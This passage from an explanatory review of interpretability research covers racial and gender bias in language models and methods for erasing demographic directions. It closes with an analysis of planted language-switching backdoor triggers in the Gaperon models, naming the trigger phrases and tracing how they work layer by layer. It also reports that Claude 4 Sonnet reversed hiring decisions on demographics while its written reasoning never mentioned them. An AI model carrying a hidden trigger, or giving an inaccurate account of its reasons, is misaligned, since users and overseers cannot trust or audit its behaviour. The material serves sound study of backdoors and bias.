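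Tripathy and Buckmann then compared the activations at the last token, where the model produces its answer. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for white names from the average for Black names. The length of this difference grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, so information about the name had clearly reached that token. They interpret the growth as the model amplifying a racial signal.

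However, the whole activation can also grow from layer to layer. Tripathy and Buckmann report that the difference began to grow at layer 24 and peaked at layer 46, but was about 1 per cent of the activation's size at both layers. The signal was therefore no stronger at layer 46 relative to the rest of the activation.

In the final layer, the length of the difference between the activations for the two names in a pair fell to about 8. Tripathy and Buckmann see this drop as a last safeguard that suppresses the signal, but a change of scale could also explain it. Gemma rescales its activations just before it computes the scores for each token, and the software library they used normally returns the last activation after that rescaling. If the model had suppressed the difference, the two activations should have become more alike. But their cosine similarity, which was close to 1 in all the earlier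 layers, dipped slightly.

### Does steering reveal a suppressed bias?

Tripathy and Buckmann tested whether the difference could affect decisions by adding multiples of it to the activations for 100 pairs. The model had approved 32 of the applications with white names. Steering these towards the average for Black names at layers 18 to 24, with a multiple of 40, turned nearly all 32 approvals into denials. Steering in the early or late layers had little effect.

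Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model keeps a racial signal relevant to its decisions and learns to suppress its influence. I doubt this because the steering was so strong. Replacing a white name with a Black one shifts the activation by about 1 per cent on average, and the approval rates show that this has almost no effect on decisions. The smallest shift they tried by steering was 5 times as large, and a shift 40 times as large is about 40 per cent of the activation. Their experiment therefore shows what would happen if the signal were many times stronger than any of these names makes it.

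Tripathy and Buckmann also took the difference from a late layer, layer 46, and added it at layer 24. A multiple of 10 was enough to reverse all 32 approvals. They infer that the late signal is still relevant to the decision and isn't just accumulated noise. It may well be relevant, but the layer 46 vector is also much longer than the layer 24 vector. If it were ten times as long, adding 10 times the layer 46 vector would be a larger change than adding 40 times the layer 24 vector.

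The placebo test has the same weakness. Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the procedure with pairs of names from the same racial group. The average difference was a much shorter vector, and steering with it reversed far fewer approvals. This is evidence that the original difference comes from something that separates the two lists of names, since ordinary variation between names mostly averages out. But they scaled the shorter vector by the same multiples, so the placebo also changed the model's activations less. They don't report a test with a random vector of the same length as the original.

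Such a control matters because some models are easy to disturb. When Holmov and colleagues added random vectors of the same length as their steering vectors, a Llama model changed 13 per cent of its answers about the user, and a Qwen model changed 27 per cent. Tripathy and Buckmann found a more obvious disturbance when they steered Llama 3.1. In the layers sensitive to steering, the combined probability of "A" and "B" fell below 50 per cent, so the model was no longer properly following the instruction to give one of those answers.

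Besides race, the two lists of names may also differ in how common the names are or what social class they suggest. A placebo that mixes names within a racial group would not reveal an average difference between the groups. A better placebo would compare rare names with common ones, or working-class names with upper-class ones, within the same racial group.

### The asymmetry

Tripathy and Buckmann tested steering in four combinations in Gemma, and it worked in only one. Moving approved white-named applications towards the Black average produced denials, but moving denied Black-named applications towards the white average produced few approvals. The other two combinations also had little effect. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model has a directional bias that does not show up in its ordinary decisions.

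This pattern does count against one objection. A vector of the same length in the opposite direction left most approvals in place, so the denials weren't simply the model's response to any large disturbance. But the asymmetry could arise even if steering has equal and opposite effects in the two directions. The model approves an application when the logit for "A" minus the logit for "B", which I will call the margin, is above zero. Suppose that steering towards the Black average always lowers the margin by 3 and steering towards the white average always raises it by 3. Suppose also that approvals tend to be close to the threshold and denials far below it:

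| Application | Margin before | Steered towards | Margin after | Decision changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White name, approved | 2 | Black average | −1 | yes |
| Black name, approved | 2 | White average | 5 | no |
| White name, denied | −5 | Black average | −8 | no |
| Black name, denied | −5 | White average | −2 | no |

These invented numbers reproduce the result without any asymmetry in how the model processes race. Tripathy and Buckmann recorded the margin for every application, so it is easy to check whether real denials are further from the threshold. They could tell the two explanations apart by comparing the average change in margin instead of the number of reversed decisions.

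Qwen2.5, a model with 14 billion parameters, showed the reverse asymmetry. It also approved both groups at equal rates, but steering mostly changed its decisions on applications with Black names, and the later layers were the sensitive ones. The pattern in Gemma therefore can't be a general rule about how such models link race to creditworthiness. It is based on 32 approvals in one model, so I think it still needs replication.

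### No single feature for race

Tripathy and Buckmann also looked for SAE features that respond to the names. They used four of the SAEs that Google publishes for Gemma 3, each with about 16,000 features, at layers 12, 24, 31 and 41. They estimated how much each feature's activity differed between the two groups of names, controlling for the financial details and the county. The features with the largest differences had no apparent connection with race.

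They suggest that the information may be spread over many features, or the dictionaries may be too small to have a feature for it. The input may matter too, since these applications suggest race only through a name, while the hospital notes gave an SAE much more to respond to.

*No Matter Who You Are* (Sun, Jun and colleagues, 2026), a study of how chatbots treat the person they address, adds little on this point. The team trained Gemma 2 models to answer a user called "John" and found that the models were about as sycophantic, or prone to flattery and agreement, towards users with five other names from different cultures. In a plot of the smaller model's activations along the few directions in which they vary most, the names did not form clusters. Such a plot could easily miss a 1 per cent difference, and the study did not look for race or gender.

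The internal difference may also be unrelated to bias. A model has to keep track of the applicant's name to write them a letter, and doing so may activate some of what it has learned about similar names. To show that the model suppresses a bias, a researcher would have to find and remove a component that cancels the name's effect, then see whether approval rates diverge at natural strength.

### Indirect cues and film recommendations

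The mortgage study found no effect of names on decisions. Models' answers do change when the cues are richer and the question is more open. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, used GPT-4o to write five-turn conversations that never state the user's category. In each turn, the user gives a cue, such as a Kwanzaa celebration, the slang phrase "no cap" or a question about playground games. A matched conversation covers the same topics with neutral remarks. Both conversations end with a request for five films.

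There were nine kinds of cue: Black, Asian and white; male and female; and child, adolescent, adult and older adult. Yan and colleagues tested each on 50 pairs of conversations in five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They measured the change in the recommendations in two ways. The first compares the plot summaries of the films, using a separate model that turns each set of summaries into a list of numbers:

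plot shift = 1 − cosine similarity.

The second is the change in the share of films that GPT-4o classifies as typical of the group. For instance, it classified Korean cinema and anime as Asian, and Westerns as white. A human who classified a sample of the films agreed with GPT-4o on 93 per cent for race, 83 per cent for gender and 63 per cent for age.

The recommendations changed significantly in 31 of the 45 combinations of model and cue. Black cues and child cues had an effect in all five models. White cues had no effect in any model, possibly because the models already recommend what they would recommend to a white user. Holmov and colleagues found a similar pattern when they averaged their probe results over all their conversations, where the typical user was classified as male, European and middle-income. That can't be the whole explanation, because male cues did change the recommendations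 in Llama. The cues for white users may also have been weaker or less distinctive.

### Does the internal change track the change in the films?

For each pair of conversations, Yan and colleagues measured how far the cues moved the activation at the last token:

s = ‖h_cued − h_neutral‖ / ‖h_query‖.

Here h_query is the activation when the model sees only the request for films. They averaged s over the ten layers where patching activations from the cued conversation into the neutral one moved the model's next-token prediction furthest towards its prediction in the cued conversation.

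Larger internal changes usually came with larger changes in the films. The highest correlation was 0.87, between the internal change and the plot shift for Asian cues in Llama. For Black cues, the correlation with the plot shift ranged from 0.49 to 0.82 depending on the model, and the correlation with the share of typical films ranged from 0.72 to 0.85. For white cues, the correlation with the plot shift was never above 0.34. Correlations tended to be weaker where the cues had less effect on the films.

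This links the activations to behaviour, but s measures only how far the activation moved, not in which direction, so a high correlation doesn't require a direction for race. If the researchers had replaced neutral remarks with remarks about submarines, the conversations with the most vivid remarks would presumably have changed both the activations and the films the most. The researchers also chose the layers for their effect on the output in the same conversations, which may have raised the correlations somewhat.

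Yan and colleagues acknowledge the larger problem that their cues also introduce topics. Someone who mentions Kwanzaa may get films about Black families because the model associates the festival with those films, without inferring anything about the user. Yan and colleagues do not claim that the model makes such an inference. One way to separate these explanations would be to keep the topic the same and change the speaker. "We played tag in the playground at break" and "I watched my grandson play tag in the playground" are both about playgrounds, but a child probably wrote the first and an older adult the second. If the films differed with the speaker's age, that would be better evidence that the model infers something about the user.

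A smaller test on Llama also suggests that the effect of the cues varies with the request. The correlation between s and the share of recommendations typical of women was 0.66 when the final request was for films, but with the same conversations it was 0.17 for books and −0.10 for articles. If the model inferred the user's gender and applied it to every request, I would expect these correlations to be closer together, although the classification of books and articles may also be less reliable.

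### Two cues in one conversation

Real users give several cues at once, so Yan and colleagues also combined them in pairs, such as Black and female. Each combined conversation had four turns, with two cues of each kind. For comparison, they made two more versions of it by replacing one pair of cues or the other with neutral remarks. If v_A and v_B are the internal changes from the single kinds of cue, and v_AB is the change from both together, they looked for the weights a and b that make

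a v_A + b v_B

as close as possible to v_AB. In Llama, with race and gender, the best weights averaged 0.84 and 0.80, where 1 and 1 would be exact addition. Their measure of fit is 1 minus the length of what is left over, divided by the length of v_AB. Averaged over all models and pairs of cues, this was 0.65, compared with 0.44 for the better of the two vectors alone.

Most of the fit seems to come from the particular sentences used, because the combined conversation contains the same sentences as the two single versions. Yan and colleagues describe the addition as the model integrating two identity directions, but when they used v_A and v_B from a different conversation with the same kinds of cue, the fit fell to 0.095. If the vectors mainly represented "Black" and "female", those from another conversation should have worked nearly as well. Only a small part of each vector can be common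 to all conversations about the same category.

With both kinds of cue present, the films changed by less than the sum of the changes from each kind alone. In the three models for which Yan and colleagues report the figure, the combined plot shift was 28 to 38 per cent below that sum. They conclude that the activations combine roughly linearly but the behaviour does not. Some of the shortfall may come from how they measured it, because any change of wording, even one unrelated to demographics, can alter a list of films. Suppose that this ordinary variation adds 0.1 to every plot shift and each kind of cue adds another 0.1. The single shifts are then 0.2 each and sum to 0.4, but the combined shift is 0.3, which is 25 per cent lower even though the effects of the cues add up exactly. A list of five films also has limited room for two sets of stereotypes.

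In a few cases, one category changed the effect of another. In Llama, Black cues produced more race-typed films than white cues did, by 26 percentage points when the user also gave female cues but by only 10 points with male cues. Of 405 comparisons testing for such interactions, 12 remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

### Removing the direction for one kind of cue

The strongest evidence that the models use a shared direction comes from ablation. Yan and colleagues averaged the internal changes from one kind of cue over many conversations, which leaves mainly what those conversations have in common. They subtracted the part that lay along the direction for the other kind of cue and scaled the result to length one. While the model wrote its answer, they then replaced each activation h with

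h′ = h − α(v · h)v.

This is ablation by projection when α = 1. With α = 5, the intervention multiplies the score along v by −4, so it strongly reverses the direction instead of removing it.

They tested three models, with three pairs of categories and two directions for each pair, which gives 18 cases. For each case, they reported the strength that most reduced the share of films typical of the category. The share fell significantly in seven cases. In three of these, the share for the other category in the conversation stayed about the same, so the ablation was selective. The table shows those three and the clearest failure, with all changes in percentage points:

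| Model | Cues | Direction | Strength α | Change in its own films | Change in the other category's films | Change in its own films at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | race and gender | gender | 5 | −16.9 | +0.4 | −0.9 |
| Mistral | gender and age | gender | 5 | −3.9 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Llama | race and gender | race | 2 | −3.0 | +0.2 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | race and age | race | 4 | −13.0 | −10.4 | −5.9 |

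None of the three selective cases was significant when the direction was removed exactly (α = 1). The selectivity therefore comes from pushing the activations past zero, and it does not show that the models normally rely on a separate direction for gender or race. Exact removal had its clearest effect in Qwen3-8B, where the share of race-typed films fell by 5.9 points. In a separate run with a stricter control, the share fell by 6.0 points, while changing each activation by the same amount along a random direction raised it by 0.9 points. Something the race cues had in common therefore affected this model's recommendations. But at higher strengths, removing it also reduced the share of films typical of an age group, so it may have more to do with adapting to the user in general than with race.

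Holmov and colleagues had similar trouble keeping attributes apart when they steered a Llama model's answers about its user. Their method changed the answer about the intended attribute 78 per cent of the time, but also changed the answers about the other attributes 37 per cent of the time.

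## Does removing a demographic direction remove the bias?

If a model stored all its information about gender in one direction, removing that direction would remove any gender bias and leave everything else alone. Removal is a more demanding test than probing, because it succeeds only if nothing else in the model carries enough of the information to produce the bias, while a probe needs only one direction that carries some of it. Deleting race features barely narrowed the racial gap on real hospital notes, and removing the directions for demographic cues rarely changed film recommendations selectively. Other experiments have had more success, most clearly with hiring decisions.

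### The gender direction in word vectors

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) made the idea famous with *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* They studied an embedding with 300 numbers per word, trained on Google News, and subtracted the vectors in ten pairs such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son". A single direction explained most of the variation among the ten differences, though they were not parallel, and the researchers took it as the gender direction. The occupations furthest towards "she" were homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and those furthest towards "he" included maestro, skipper and philosopher.

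"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker? Debiasing Word Embeddings" left gender in words such as "queen" and "father", which have a gender by definition. For words that should be neutral, such as "nurse", it used projection to remove the gender direction from the vector, then rescaled the vector to length one. It also adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that "babysit" would be equally close to both.

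Bias can also link two gender-neutral words. In the original embedding, "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed 67 per cent of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to the gender direction. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed that many such links survive the removal. For example, "nurse" no longer leaned towards "she", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". They took the 500 words that had originally leaned most towards each gender, leaving out words like "mother", and sorted their edited vectors into two clusters without labels. The clusters matched the original lean for 92.5 per cent of the words, compared with 99.9 per cent before the edit. A non-linear classifier trained on 1,000 edited vectors recovered the original lean of 4,000 others with 88.9 per cent accuracy.

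Some of this structure is harmless. The most female words included "bra" and "breastfeeding" and the most male ones "rookie" and "training camp", so the clusters may partly separate clothing and childcare from sport. Making an embedding fair does not require moving "rookie" closer to "bra". But a program that screens CVs could use such topics as a proxy for gender, which worried Gonen and Goldberg. They concluded that the gender direction measures a word's association with gender but does not determine it.

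### What linear erasure guarantees

Several directions can each carry part of the information about a category, so one response was to remove more of them. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to predict the category, removed its direction, and repeated this on what was left. Their gender experiments on word vectors used 35 rounds. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) reported in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that a single projection, along the difference of means, gave comparable protection against linear classifiers.

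These results are compatible because a classifier's direction usually differs from the difference of means. In the earlier example, where the category affects only the first number and text length affects both, the difference of means is (1, 0) but the probe's weights are proportional to (1, −1). If we remove the probe's direction, the averages still differ by (0.5, 0.5), so a new classifier can find the category. Removing the difference of means, (1, 0), makes the averages equal.

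Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average activation. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average activation, so groups with the same average activation also get the same average score. Under the usual measures of error, scores that vary around an average cannot do better than giving everyone that average.

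Their method, also called LEACE, makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For two groups whose averages differ by δ, it amounts to

h′ = h − [w · (h − μ) / (w · δ)] δ, with w = Σ⁻¹δ.

Here μ is the average activation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers in the activation vary together. The method measures the category with w, much as a good probe would, but subtracts it along the difference of means. In the example, w is proportional to (1, −1), so the method removes the category from the first number but keeps the information about length. Plain projection would remove both.

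The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, so a non-linear one may still recover the category. It also covers only averages over everyone, and in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that this leaves a gap whenever the category correlates with the task. Suppose a set of biographies has equal numbers of women and men, and 80 per cent of the women but only 20 per cent of the men are nurses, while everyone else is a professor. Suppose also that, after erasure, some score is still 1 point higher for nurses than for professors of the same gender. Profession alone would then raise the women's average by 0.6 above the men's. The averages can be equal only if women score 0.6 lower than men in the same profession:

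| | Nurses | Professors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Men | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

Anyone who knows a person's profession can therefore use the score to help guess that person's gender. The only way to prevent this is to erase the profession information too. He and colleagues found this leakage after LEACE in all four general-purpose image models they tested. Their proof applies to any vectors, including language model activations.

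Fairness often means comparing people in the same position. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the activations of BERT, an older language model, on short biographies. For each profession, they then measured the difference between how often a classifier recognised it for women and for men. Across all professions, the typical difference fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after erasure, while accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. But when they retrained the classifier on the erased activations, the difference rose to 0.158, undoing about two-thirds of the improvement.

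### Letting people choose what to delete

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used the same collection of biographies but had people decide what to remove. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting either profession or gender. On a balanced test set, its answers matched the person's gender far more often than their profession.

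The researchers identified 67 SAE features that contributed to the classifier's answers and read texts that strongly activated each one. They set 55 of them to zero because they judged them irrelevant to profession. Some of these, for example, promote words associated with women. The table gives accuracy on the balanced test set, where guessing gender would be right 50 per cent of the time. The worst group is the one with the lowest profession accuracy among male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

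| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After deleting 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After deleting 55 features and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| After ablating 55 neurons instead | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The neurons did worse even though the researchers chose them using the balanced data, which they did not use to choose the features.

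The retraining result is especially good evidence because the data was as lopsided as before. The classifier could have gone back to using gender, but it didn't, so deleting the features seems to have left little gender information that was easier to use than profession.

This success is evidence against a single gender direction, because it required deleting dozens of features in different parts of the model. Marks and colleagues also knew that gender was the misleading cue because they had designed the data themselves. An auditor without that knowledge might find it harder to judge which features are irrelevant.

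### Race and gender in hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks removed much less, only one direction for race and one for gender at each layer, in four open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. They gave the models real CVs for jobs in information technology, changed the names and pronouns, and told the models not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by at most about 2 percentage points. When the researchers added the company's name, the job's location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page, the gap rose to as much as 11 points, in favour of Black candidates. The models also favoured women over men.

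Commercial models showed similar biases. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 CVs when the candidate's demographic details changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender as a factor, so reading it would not have revealed the bias.

Setting the scores along the race and gender directions to zero severely damaged the Gemma 3 models. Karvonen and Marks instead moved each score to the midpoint between the two groups' averages, at every token and every layer. The gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1 point.

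The directions came from artificial descriptions of decisions but carried over to a different kind of text. They also removed the bias when the CV suggested race only through membership of a college's alumni network. The colleges were Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which are predominantly white. A direction that responded only to particular first names could not have done this. The colleges also differ in prestige, but the directions are unlikely to have mainly tracked that, because they were found from names and other demographic cues in unrelated scenarios.

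But the intervention had side effects. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral and 3.7 points for the smaller Gemma 3 model. That Gemma model also interviewed 67 per cent of candidates in the realistic setting, up from 53.5 per cent. Karvonen and Marks say that such changes mainly reflect the correction of bias, but the correction is too small to explain a rise of 13.5 points. If a racial gap of 12 points closes and both groups end up somewhere between their old rates, the average moves by at most 6 points. Closing an equally large gender gap could add another 6, for a total of 12. The intervention must therefore have changed something else as well, perhaps how demanding the model was.

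### A race representation that depends on the prompt

Nguyen and Tan (2025) got a less encouraging result in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They asked Gemma 2B to admit or reject university applicants based on their names, grades, clubs and letters of recommendation. The model accepted 62 per cent of applicants with white names but about 50 per cent of those with Black names. Instructions not to discriminate either increased the bias or made the model reject almost everyone.

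To find a representation of race, they used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until patching along it gives the desired output. They searched for a subspace, or set of directions, and got the best results with a 500-dimensional subspace of the 2,048-dimensional activation. In up to 85 per cent of test cases, copying this part of the activation from another applicant's run, at the last token in one layer, had the same effect on the decision as changing the name. To reduce bias, they replaced this part with its average over four racial groups.

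The bias score measures how much the model's decision on the same application varies between an Asian, a Black, a Latino and a white name. It is the standard deviation of the four decisions, counting acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0, averaged over all applications and multiplied by 100. The score is 0 if the name never matters and 50 if the model always accepts two of the groups and rejects the other two. Averaging the race subspace, with a separate subspace for each task, lowered the score from 13.5 to 5.8 for admissions and from 8.6 to 5.3 for hiring.

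Removing a random subspace of the same size lowered both scores to exactly zero, but only because the model then rejected every applicant. A bias score is therefore meaningless without the acceptance rate. This also affects how to read the next test, in which Nguyen and Tan took a subspace from the admissions task and applied it elsewhere:

| New setting | Original bias | Race subspace averaged | Random subspace removed | Change in acceptance after race averaging |
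|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 7.3 | 2.7 | 4.0 | +4 points |
| Admissions, profile as a list | 9.5 | 3.1 | 6.5 | −37 points |
| Admissions, race stated | 22.3 | 4.8 | 23.0 | +21 points |

They conclude that the subspace carries over to hiring but not to the other two settings. Even in hiring, the success is modest, since removing a random subspace eliminated almost half of the bias. With the list format, the score fell because the model accepted only 1 to 5 per cent of each group. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, replacing the entire activation with an average worked about as well as averaging only the race subspace, so the improvement may have little to do with race.

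Stating the race also produced a different bias. Gemma had favoured white names, but it accepted only 19 per cent of applicants the prompt described as white, compared with at least 57 per cent of every other group. The subspace came from cases in which a white name tended to help, so there is no strong reason to expect it to contain whatever made the word "White" count against an applicant.

### Keeping the category and removing the stereotype

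A model that could no longer recognise any demographic category would be less useful, for example to someone studying discrimination. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller asked whether stereotypes can be removed while recognition remains. They gave Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters lists of eight names or professions and told it to assign a race or gender to each. The names had correct answers in the dataset, but there is no correct race for a janitor. For professions, they therefore measured how far the model's answers departed from an even split:

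KL = the sum of P(c) log(P(c) / R(c)) over all categories c.

Here P(c) is the share of answers in category c and R(c) is the share in an even split. The result is 0 if the model assigns every race to a profession equally often, and increases as the answers concentrate on one race.

They then set SAE features to zero, drawing on the 100 highest-ranked features in each layer. One ranking used each feature's estimated effect on the answer, and the other used the correlation between its activity and the demographic label. The results for race were:

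| Task used to find the features | Ranking | Names classified correctly | Stereotyping of professions (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No features removed | – | 94.9% | 0.91 |
| Names | Effect on the answer | 92.9% | 0.60 |
| Names | Correlation with race | 95.2% | 1.13 |
| Names | High in both rankings | 95.1% | 1.78 |
| Professions | Correlation with race | 81.1% | 1.01 |

Removing the features with the largest effects in the name task reduced stereotyping by about a third and barely affected the model's recognition of race. Removing the features that correlated with race in the profession task harmed recognition and slightly increased stereotyping. Recognising race and stereotyping must therefore depend partly on different features. This fits the earlier finding that the features contributing most to the bias were active on formal and technical language.

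Removing the features that ranked highly in both lists nearly doubled the stereotyping, even though they seemed the obvious ones to remove. The most successful ablation made the answers more even for engineers and sheriffs but less even for some other jobs, such as janitor and carpenter. In another task, the model had to assign an education level to each profession. Removing the features with the largest effects on that task made it answer "Bachelor" far too often and increased its deviation from official US figures by 75.5 per cent. Shan and Mueller interpret this as the model falling back on the most common answer once it loses more specific information.

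The results also depended on whether the model had to write the race before or after the name or profession. When the race came first, the ablations increased racial stereotyping and made the model worse at classifying names.

For gender, removing features found in the name task reduced stereotyping by only about 7 per cent at best. The team also tested the model on WinoGender sentences that contradict gender stereotypes. Accuracy rose from 69.6 to 79.6 per cent when they removed the features with the largest effects in the gender and profession task. It rose almost as much, to 78.3 per cent, when they removed the features that ranked highly in both tasks, even though removing those features had slightly increased stereotyping in the main test. The improvement on WinoGender may therefore be weak evidence of which features cause the stereotypes.

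### Why the results differ

The two hiring studies may have reached different results because they edited different parts of the model's computation. Nguyen and Tan edited only the last token at one layer. This left the activations at the applicant's name intact, so attention in later layers could bring information about race back to the last token. Karvonen and Marks edited every token at every layer, which leaves far fewer ways for that information to reach the decision. Belrose and colleagues recommend fitting erasures in order from the first layer to the last, because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive. The success of edits at every layer suggests that race influences the decision mainly through one direction per layer, though the direction may differ between layers.

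The two studies also found their directions differently. One averaged over many kinds of decision, which cancels much of what is peculiar to one prompt, while the other optimised a subspace on a single template and so could rely on that template's details. Karvonen and Marks also tested models several times larger. With so many differences, it is impossible to say which matters most. A simple way to start separating their effects would be to apply the averaged directions at only one layer of the same models.

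The effect of removing a direction may also depend on whether the text states the category. A model that sees only a name or a college has to infer race from it, and that inference may pass through a direction that a researcher can block. If the text contains the word "Black", later layers can also use any information the word adds outside that direction. This could help explain why removal failed on hospital notes, where the prompt stated the patient's race, although the researchers there removed SAE features rather than a direction at every layer.

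If removing a demographic direction eliminates a bias and an equally large change elsewhere does not, the model's decision depended on that direction in those prompts. The model may still represent the category in other ways, and Karvonen and Marks say they did not try to erase it completely. A bias that remains after removal is harder to interpret, because the model may have several copies of the category, the direction may change with the prompt, or the stereotype may depend on things that only correlate with the category, as it does with words such as "nurse" and "receptionist".

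A researcher could test what the direction represents by asking the edited model which race a CV suggests. If the model could no longer tell but could still answer other questions about the CV, the direction would carry much of what the model uses to recognise race. If it still answered correctly while treating the candidates equally, the direction would represent something narrower, such as the link between race and the hiring decision.

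## What happens inside a model when a planted trigger appears?

A planted trigger is easier to follow through a model than a demographic category, because researchers know exactly where it appears. In three 2026 papers, a group at the French research institute Inria traced the triggers in the Gaperon models from layer to layer. In the model they studied most closely, early layers combine the trigger's three Latin words into one signal. Middle layers pass it on in a form that language probes do not detect, and the last layer turns it into French words. The group also found features that detect the trigger perfectly but have no effect on the switch to French.

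The three models, 1B, 8B and 24B, are named for their approximate number of parameters in billions. *Gaperon* reports that on 1,000 new English documents, the French trigger, "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", worked 91.2 per cent of the time in the 1B model, 98.9 per cent in the 8B model and 99.3 per cent in the 24B model. The German trigger, "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum", did almost as well, although German makes up less than 1 per cent of the training text. In the training passages, the trigger can interrupt a sentence, which then continues in the other language. In one passage, a list of organisations invited to a meeting starts in English and finishes in French.

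Planting a trigger phrase in training data does not guarantee a working backdoor. The developers of Apertus, another model family, included 50 conversations with a German trigger, each repeated twice, but the trigger did not work reliably in early tests by Antoun and colleagues.

### Attention heads that also handle ordinary French

Lasnier and colleagues used activation patching to find the attention heads that contribute to the switch. They ran a model on English passages followed by a fake Latin phrase and replaced one head's output with its average output after the real trigger. They then measured how much more likely the first token of a French continuation became. To find the heads that handle ordinary French, they took each head's average output on French passages and inserted it into runs on English ones, with no trigger in either. They kept the ten heads with the largest effects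 from each search and compared the two lists with the Jaccard index:

J = (heads on both lists) / (heads on at least one list).

For French in the 8B model, the lists contained 15 different heads and shared five of them, so J was 0.33. For German, they shared six heads, so J was 0.43. Across all three models, J was at least 0.18, which corresponds to three shared heads. The 8B model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share only 0.1 heads on average.

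The shared heads seem to be part of the model's general machinery for choosing a language. In the 8B model, any two of French, German, Italian and Spanish share at least five of their ten heads, although nobody planted triggers for Italian or Spanish. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the backdoor uses this existing machinery instead of a separate circuit.

That conclusion fits the end of the computation better than the beginning. Most of the trigger heads in the 8B model are in the last third of the layers, and anything that makes a model write French has to raise the scores of French words somewhere near the end. Some overlap would occur there even if the earlier steps had nothing to do with language. A shared head can also produce different outputs after the trigger than after ordinary text in the same language. Lasnier and colleagues compared the average outputs of one shared head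 in the 8B model after the French trigger and after French text, and the cosine similarity was only 0.37. The highest value for any model and language was 0.80.

They also ablated the shared heads and compared the effect with that of ablating the same number of random heads. The models became worse at predicting German continuations, both after the German trigger and after German text. Predictions of French continuations barely worsened in the 8B and 24B models, possibly because these models learned so much French that they have several ways of producing it. So the shared heads can push the two larger models towards French, but these models don't need them to switch.

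### How three words become one signal

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, by Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), traces the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8B model, numbered 0 to 31. The team corrupted the trigger, then restored the correct activation at its last token, one layer at a time. Restoring it in the first layers had little effect, because it did not yet contain information about the rest of the phrase. The effect rose most steeply around layers 4 and 5, so by about layer 7 the model had combined the phrase into a signal at the last token. The exact layer where this begins is uncertain, because restoring layer 3 recovered 1 per cent of the trigger's effect when the team had corrupted the trigger with random noise, but 47 per cent when they had replaced it with common English words.

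Lasnier and colleagues also found that the signal forms early, usually between 7.5 and 25 per cent of the way through the model. The German trigger in the 1B model was an exception. Its signal first appeared at an earlier token of the phrase and moved to the last token around layer 12.

An auditor looking for a single "trigger head" in layers 3 to 6 of the 8B model would not find one. When Kulumba and colleagues patched the heads in these layers one at a time, none recovered more than about 3 per cent of the effect, and the top ten together accounted for 20 to 25 per cent.

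The order of the tokens within each word matters a great deal. When the team scrambled the nine tokens across the three words, the model favoured French on only 12 per cent of prompts, compared with 98 per cent for the intact trigger. The order of the words matters much less:

| Order of the three words | Pairs of words still in their original order | Switches to French |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 98.9% |
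| 1, 3, 2 | 2 | 96.2% |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 96.6% |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 | 96.4% |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 96.4% |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 69.8% |

Kulumba and colleagues suggest that some heads first assemble each word from its tokens, and that the model then adds up the contributions of the three words. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, which would explain why four of the new orders work so well. But the full reversal should then work too, and it fails almost a third of the time. The reversal is the only arrangement in which no two words keep their relative order, so the model seems to use some information about order. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the reversal puts the words in positions that later heads aren't set up to handle.

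The training passages contained the words in only one order, so the model learned a broader rule than its developers planted. A feature label that gave only the exact phrase would be too narrow.

### A signal that language probes miss

Kulumba and colleagues followed the signal through the middle layers by training a probe at each layer to separate 30 French sentences from their English translations. The probes classified ordinary French as French at every layer. But after the trigger, they gave French a probability near zero in layers 17 to 26, and the probability returned to almost 1 only at the last layer.

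In runs with the intact trigger, replacing the activation at the trigger's last token with a corrupted one stopped the switch at every layer, so the signal was still there. This is expected for late layers, because the model computes the next word from that activation. The result is more informative for the layers just after the signal forms. The activations at the other trigger tokens were still intact, so later heads could in principle have read the phrase again, but the switch did not return.

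The middle layers may do more than pass the signal on. Kulumba and colleagues describe layers 8 to 30 as adding nothing to the signal, but they also measured a 22 per cent effect for the attention block in layer 17. The effect varied widely between prompts, and they could not determine what the block does. Lasnier and colleagues had found a head in the same layer with a strong effect for both triggers, so the result is unlikely to be noise.

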